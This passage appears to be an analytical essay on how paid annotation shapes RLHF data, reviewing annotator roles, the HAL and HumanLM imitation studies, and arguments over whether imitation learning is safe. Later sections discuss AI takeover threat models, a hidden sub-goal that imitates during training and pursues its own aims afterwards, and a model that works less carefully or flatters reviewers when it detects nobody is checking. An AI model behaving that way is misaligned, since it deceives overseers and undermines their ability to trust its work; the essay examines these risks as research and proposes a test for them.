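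The conclusion follows separately for each feature of the text. If a model reproduces the data perfectly, then for any feature f,

E[f | model] − E[f | c*] = E[f | c] − E[f | c*],

so the model takes over the whole gap between the paid task, c, and the setting the developer cares about, c*. But annotators are human too, and a perfect imitator of annotators does match humans at work on that task. To complete the argument, a critic has to explain why people in some other setting would be a better model for the AI.

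### An assistant has a job too

A defender of paid data can reply that a chatbot's role is closer to an employee's than a friend's. Someone who wants help with a tax form needs accurate, patient and polite work from an assistant that follows its employer's rules. Many people do this kind of work for money, but it is uncommon in online chat. On this view, careful paid work under instructions is closer to c* than casual talk, and making the data more natural could make the assistant worse.

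This objection is strong, but it holds for only some kinds of paid work. A careers adviser and an annotator might earn the same wage for writing the same five ideas. But the adviser's client has the problem, can say that the advice missed the point, and can find another adviser. The annotator's work is judged by a reviewer who doesn't need the advice. If reviewers like long, well-organised lists, the annotator has a reason to write one even when asking the user a single question would help more.

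Annotators also often get less guidance than the objection assumes. Buyl and colleagues describe them as typically choosing the better output with few instructions. They also found that reward models could closely reproduce how annotators weighed competing principles, but that a chatbot trained with those rewards may not learn the same priorities. An assistant can therefore lose some of the annotators' judgment even when the annotators work carefully.

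It helps to split the context c into the guidelines, g, and the working conditions, w, such as pay, time limits and checks. The developer of an assistant usually wants

p(y | x, g, w*),

where w* stands for conditions that give a competent person enough time and a reason to care about the user. A rule that replies about chest pain should recommend a doctor belongs to g, and a model ought to learn it. A 20-second timer belongs to w, and its effects are a flaw. A minimum length could be either, because some companies want detailed replies and others only want proof of effort.

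### Whose judgment annotators give

Which parts of the setting to keep also depends on why the developer asked annotators. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes three roles for them. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide, in which case the designers can overrule any answer they disagree with. They may provide evidence about a fact, such as whether a drug dose is correct, or about what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a word offensive. The designers then have a reason to change their minds. Or annotators may have authority, so that their decision counts because of whom they represent, even if the designers still disagree.

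InstructGPT is a clear case of extension. OpenAI's researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they screened candidate annotators for agreement with their own answers. An annotator who works out what the company wants and writes that is doing the job correctly. Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for the cues that let participants guess what a researcher wants. These cues would spoil a psychology experiment, but here they help annotators understand what OpenAI wants. If OpenAI had wanted to know what its annotators personally found helpful, the same cues would have ruined the data.

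In 2022, researchers at Anthropic instead let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and selected them mainly for sophisticated and varied conversations rather than agreement. Coyne classifies this as evidence. But the researchers also ran a Slack channel for discussing hard cases, which could bring the crowdworkers' judgments closer to their own. OpenAI also mixed the roles by asking candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could recognise, a question about the candidates' knowledge rather than the company's wishes.

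Vague instructions can lead annotators on the same project to take on different roles. If a company tells annotators to make sure outputs are harmless, one may apply company policy, another their own conscience and a third their guess about public opinion. Coyne suggests this may partly explain why annotators often disagree, but the paper is a conceptual analysis and doesn't test the idea.

Röttger and colleagues (2022) draw a related distinction between prescriptive and descriptive annotation. In a prescriptive task, annotators must all apply the view set out in the guidelines, so disagreement suggests a mistake or an unclear rule. In a descriptive task, they give their own views, and disagreement is part of the result. Prescriptive tasks suit extension, while descriptive tasks suit gathering evidence about a community's opinions. Neither type fits questions of fact well, because these have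 a right answer that the people who wrote the guidelines may not know.

The questions and roles in the table follow Coyne's recommendations. The last column is an inference about which features of a paid job would do the most damage.

| Question | Annotators' role | Conditions that would distort the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Extend the designers' judgment, perhaps with evidence about customers | Haste; sample replies that annotators copy too closely |
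| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from a popular song? | Give evidence about a community's views | Screening for agreement with the company; pay for matching the majority |
| Is this drug dose correct? | Give evidence about a fact | Short time limits; no way to answer "cannot judge" |
| Should the chatbot take a stance on a politically disputed question? | Decide with authority | An unrepresentative group; fear that the company will reject an unwelcome answer |

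Few commercial projects could claim that their annotators have authority. Coyne thinks such authority would require a random or representative group and a developer that agrees to be bound by the group's decisions. In practice, annotators are people who want the work and have passed the company's screening.

Coyne also warns that a company that presents its annotators as independent judges while steering what they say may seem less responsible for the results. A developer that follows OpenAI's approach can avoid this by saying that its model follows the developer's guidelines, not that it reflects what humans value. The four-step argument is then much weaker. Critics can still ask how well the annotators followed the guidelines, but it hardly matters whether they behaved naturally.

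Since no single role suits every question, Coyne recommends collecting data separately for each kind of judgment. This would cost more, and developers would have to decide how much weight to give each kind when they conflict. Coyne replies that any method that combines several values into one reward has to weigh them somehow.

### Models that are meant to behave like people

A developer can't ignore naturalness if the model has to stand in for real people, for example as a practice patient for medical students or a test audience for an article. Two 2026 projects attempted this with very different data.

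In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) started with transcripts of a Turing test, in which a player chats with a human and a chatbot and guesses which is which. They kept 557 games in which both conversations had at least 50 words. GPT-5 read each pair of conversations, guessed which partner was human and gave its reasons. It was right 65% of the time, compared with 55% for the original players.

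The researchers reduced these reasons to 32 traits and later to 16. GPT-5 rated every conversation from 1 to 5 on each trait, and a statistical model learned how much each rating should count:

human-likeness = Σ wᵢaᵢ + b,

where aᵢ is the rating for trait i, wᵢ is its weight and b is a constant. With 16 traits, this formula identified whether the partner was human 77% of the time.

Eight language models, including GPT-5, then wrote 12,600 medical conversations with invented patients. Hasan and colleagues used DPO to train seven open models to favour the higher-scoring conversation in each of 7,175 pairs. These conversations contained no human writing, so the human data influenced training only through the choice of traits and their weights.

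Finally, 69 people from Prolific, who earned $15 an hour, played doctors and compared pairs of chatbot patients. With ties and weak preferences counted as partial wins, the win rate was 62% for the trained version of one Qwen model, 54% for the original version and 34% for GPT-4o-mini. Since the comparison included no human patients, it shows which chatbot seemed most human, but not how close any came to a real patient.

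The weights also reflect the Turing test. The largest is for brief, casual replies (1.37), and small typos and informal grammar also count strongly in a reply's favour (0.71). These are natural when someone is typing quickly to a stranger, but a patient describing chest pain may be neither brief nor casual. "Uses natural, idiomatic phrasing" has a negative weight (−0.73). Because the traits overlap and each weight depends on the others, this doesn't show that people avoid such phrasing, but training could still discourage it.

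The researchers also tested the score itself, an earlier step, on 146 conversations from a study of cancer communication. When every conversation with a human was paired with every conversation with an AI, the one with the human scored higher in 91% of pairs. But the human patients were actors, and the AI was the much older GPT-3.5.

*HUMANLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used data much closer to c*. The dataset contains 216,000 responses by about 26,000 people from six public sources: comments on BBC and CNN videos, Amazon book reviews, replies on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, comments on political blogs, users' messages from WildChat, and emails from the energy company Enron. The Enron emails are natural data even though the employees were paid for the work they were doing when they wrote them.

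The aim was to predict how a particular person would respond. A judge model scored each prediction out of 100 by how well it matched the main points of the real response. An open Qwen model averaged 9.5 without further training, and supervised fine-tuning on the real responses lowered this to 6.5. The fine-tuned model imitated people's tone well, but it wrote too much and often took the opposite side from the person it was imitating.

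Wu and colleagues had more success with reinforcement learning. They trained the model to describe a person's likely beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotions and way of communicating, and to write the response. A judge model rewarded the descriptions and the responses for agreeing with what the person had actually written. This raised the average to 13.2, compared with 10.4 for the best model rewarded only for its responses.

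These results suggest that natural data isn't enough if a model learns mainly its surface features. But the scoring may also put supervised fine-tuning at a disadvantage. Suppose 70% of people with a given profile would side with the writer of a Reddit post. A model that reproduced this split by random draws would match a randomly chosen person 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A model that always sided with the writer would match 70% of the time and score better, although it would represent the group less accurately. Wu and colleagues list diversity as a subject for future work.

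### A test of natural replies with a 40-word minimum

To test HumanLM with new people, Wu and colleagues recruited 111 Mechanical Turk workers. Each answered questions about their values, wrote a reply to a Reddit post and compared it with replies from three models. HumanLM's reply was the most similar to the worker's own in 41.4% of cases, compared with 30.6% and 27.9% for the other two. The paper gives two different figures, 55.9% and 68.6%, for the share of participants who rated HumanLM's replies as mostly similar or nearly identical to their own. Only 55.9% corresponds to a whole number of people out of 111.

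Workers had to write replies of at least 40 words. This minimum would have excluded many ordinary news comments, which average 35 tokens (fewer than 40 words) in the researchers' own data, and probably many Reddit replies, which average 62 tokens. Workers also had to describe their reply's stance, emotion and other qualities, using at least ten words for each. They earned $9 for a task that took 32.1 minutes on average, which is $16.82 an hour, though the paper reports about $18.

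A flat fee with several minimum lengths rewards people for reaching each minimum and moving on. The workers also hadn't chosen the post, whereas Reddit users reply to the few posts that interest them. HumanLM learned from natural replies, but this part of the evaluation compared it with replies written for a paid task.

Wu and colleagues recruited their workers on Mechanical Turk, where Xu and Malkin suspected most of their own participants of using AI. The instructions told Wu and colleagues' workers not to copy and paste from other sources, but if many used AI anyway, some of the comparisons measured how closely one model's text resembled another's.

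### The safety case for imitation

Some researchers want AI to imitate humans because they think it would be safe. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and an advanced imitator should not make such an obvious mistake.

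Cohen and Hutter reply to six counterarguments, including one from David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). People plan, so a model that imitates them well has to learn to plan. Krueger worries that the model may learn to pursue a goal as effectively as possible, since that is a simpler rule than pursuing it as a human would. For many goals, the most effective plan would involve taking control of everything. Cohen and Hutter answer that this rule fits the data badly, because even people's best efforts look nothing like plans to take over the world.

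Another counterargument, from Hubinger and colleagues (2019), is that a part of the model with its own goals might imitate humans during training and pursue those goals later. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a part would have nothing useful to do in training except approve the rest of the network's imitation, so training would tend to replace it with something simpler or put its parameters to better use. They acknowledge that their argument depends on the network's design and is not conclusive.

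Cohen and Hutter's argument covers only models that learn by supervised imitation, and most chatbots also go through reinforcement learning or DPO. Such chatbots aren't necessarily the long-term planners that Cohen and Hutter consider dangerous, but the argument doesn't show that they are safe. It doesn't cover HAL or HumanLM for the same reason, even though they are meant to resemble people.

An earlier online post, *Just Imitate Humans?*, proposes a more ambitious use of imitation. Households of "happy humans who earnestly try to follow instructions" would take turns at a computer while a system recorded what they saw and typed. Developers would then run many fast copies of the resulting model. These copies might monitor computers and people to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. In a later version of the proposal, the system lets the household make a decision whenever it expects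 to learn enough from their answer.

One commenter objected that people are fairly harmless when they have little power over others but often become dangerous when they gain it. Others thought the imitations might realise they were software and panic, or that developers could build a dangerous AI long before they could imitate a human accurately. Neither the proposal nor the objections are based on experiments.

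### The robot that drops the blocks

In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano argues that a realistic machine can't copy a person exactly, because machines and people have different abilities, and that its closest copy may be useless. He still sees the appeal of a "copycat" that does whatever it predicts its user would do.

His example is a person who stacks some blocks in three seconds 95% of the time and drops them the other 5%. A robot can stack the blocks only by taking ten seconds, but it can drop them just as the person does. With the loss function from supervised fine-tuning, training would minimise

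L = −0.95 log q(fast stack) − 0.05 log q(drop).

Slow stacking doesn't appear in the formula because the person never does it. If the robot has only a tiny chance of stacking the blocks fast, it gets the lowest loss by dropping them on nearly every attempt, but the developer wants it to stack them slowly.

*Just Imitate Humans?* disagrees in its comments, arguing that a good imitator will learn to do everything people do that it is capable of learning. It calls wanting the imitator to complete the task in some other way "just a wish for safe AGI". This defends imitation as a way to avoid dangerous behaviour but concedes that an imitator may be a poor assistant.

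A language model that copies doctors' confidence about drug doses without knowing the right doses fails similarly but less visibly. It would do better to look up the dose or admit that it doesn't know. Doctors who write demonstrations rarely need to do either, and a tight time limit would discourage them from looking up a dose even when they need to.

Christiano's fallback is to train the machine to maximise something, such as a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. HAL and HumanLM work roughly this way, with a language model as the rater. A robot trained like this could learn to stack the blocks slowly, but it would no longer be the pure imitator that Cohen and Hutter defend. If the raters are annotators, their pay and instructions affect the result again.

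### Imitating people who are checked and paid

Cohen and Hutter compare AI with humans in general. An AI that imitated annotators would copy people who knew that someone might inspect their work and refuse to pay for it. Such people haven't taken over the world either, so the central argument against extinction risk still holds. It is less clear that the AI would be trustworthy in ordinary ways.

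If every demonstration comes from someone whose work a reviewer might check, the data fit "people do careful work" and "people do careful work when someone may check it" equally well. A model trained on the data might follow either pattern when there are signs that nobody will check its work. Its pretraining data might favour the second, since people have written a lot about employees who work less carefully when the manager is away.

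The table sets out the steps from paid data to an untrustworthy model and what supports each one here.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| People take less care when less of their pay depends on it | An experiment: Ho and colleagues' proofreaders found fewer mistakes when their base pay was nearly guaranteed |
| A model learns when people take care, as well as how careful work looks | Reasoning, with indirect support from models that learned individual writers' habits |
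| The model can tell that nobody is checking its work | Reasoning only |
| The model then works less carefully | Reasoning only |
| Its behaviour stays within the range of what humans do | Cohen and Hutter's argument, which is also reasoning |

Review could also weaken part of Cohen and Hutter's reply to Krueger, which relies on human work looking different from the best possible pursuit of a goal. If reviewers reject odd and careless replies, the remaining data may look more like the work of someone whose only goal is to get replies accepted. A model could learn that goal more easily than the varied motives of many annotators. This is speculative, and a model that learned that goal would be more likely to flatter reviewers than to seize power, because the data would contain flattery.

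The effect of incentives on the households in *Just Imitate Humans?* could even be an advantage. *Just Imitate Humans?* predicts that operators will control the imitations with "carrots and sticks", by showing them things that the original people associated with rewards or punishments. Imitations of people who worked for pay might respond well to this. But they might also copy what some workers do to get paid, such as waiting out a timer or pasting in a chatbot's answer, because the system would record everything the workers typed. An imitation that worked out that it was software might also stop caring about wages, because it could not spend them.

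The greatest uncertainty is how annotators would behave if they had more power. They can't overrule their reviewers or run thousands of copies of themselves, so their work contains few examples of this. Natural conversations would help only a little, because most people never have that kind of power either.

A developer could test the less dramatic steps. It could tell some annotators that a reviewer will read every reply and others, truthfully, that nobody will and that their pay is certain. It could then train one model on both sets of replies, with each reply labelled by condition. If the model took less care whenever the label was "unreviewed", it would have learned how people respond to checks as well as how they write. The developer could then replace the label with a description of the same conditions in ordinary words, to see whether the model still behaved differently between them.
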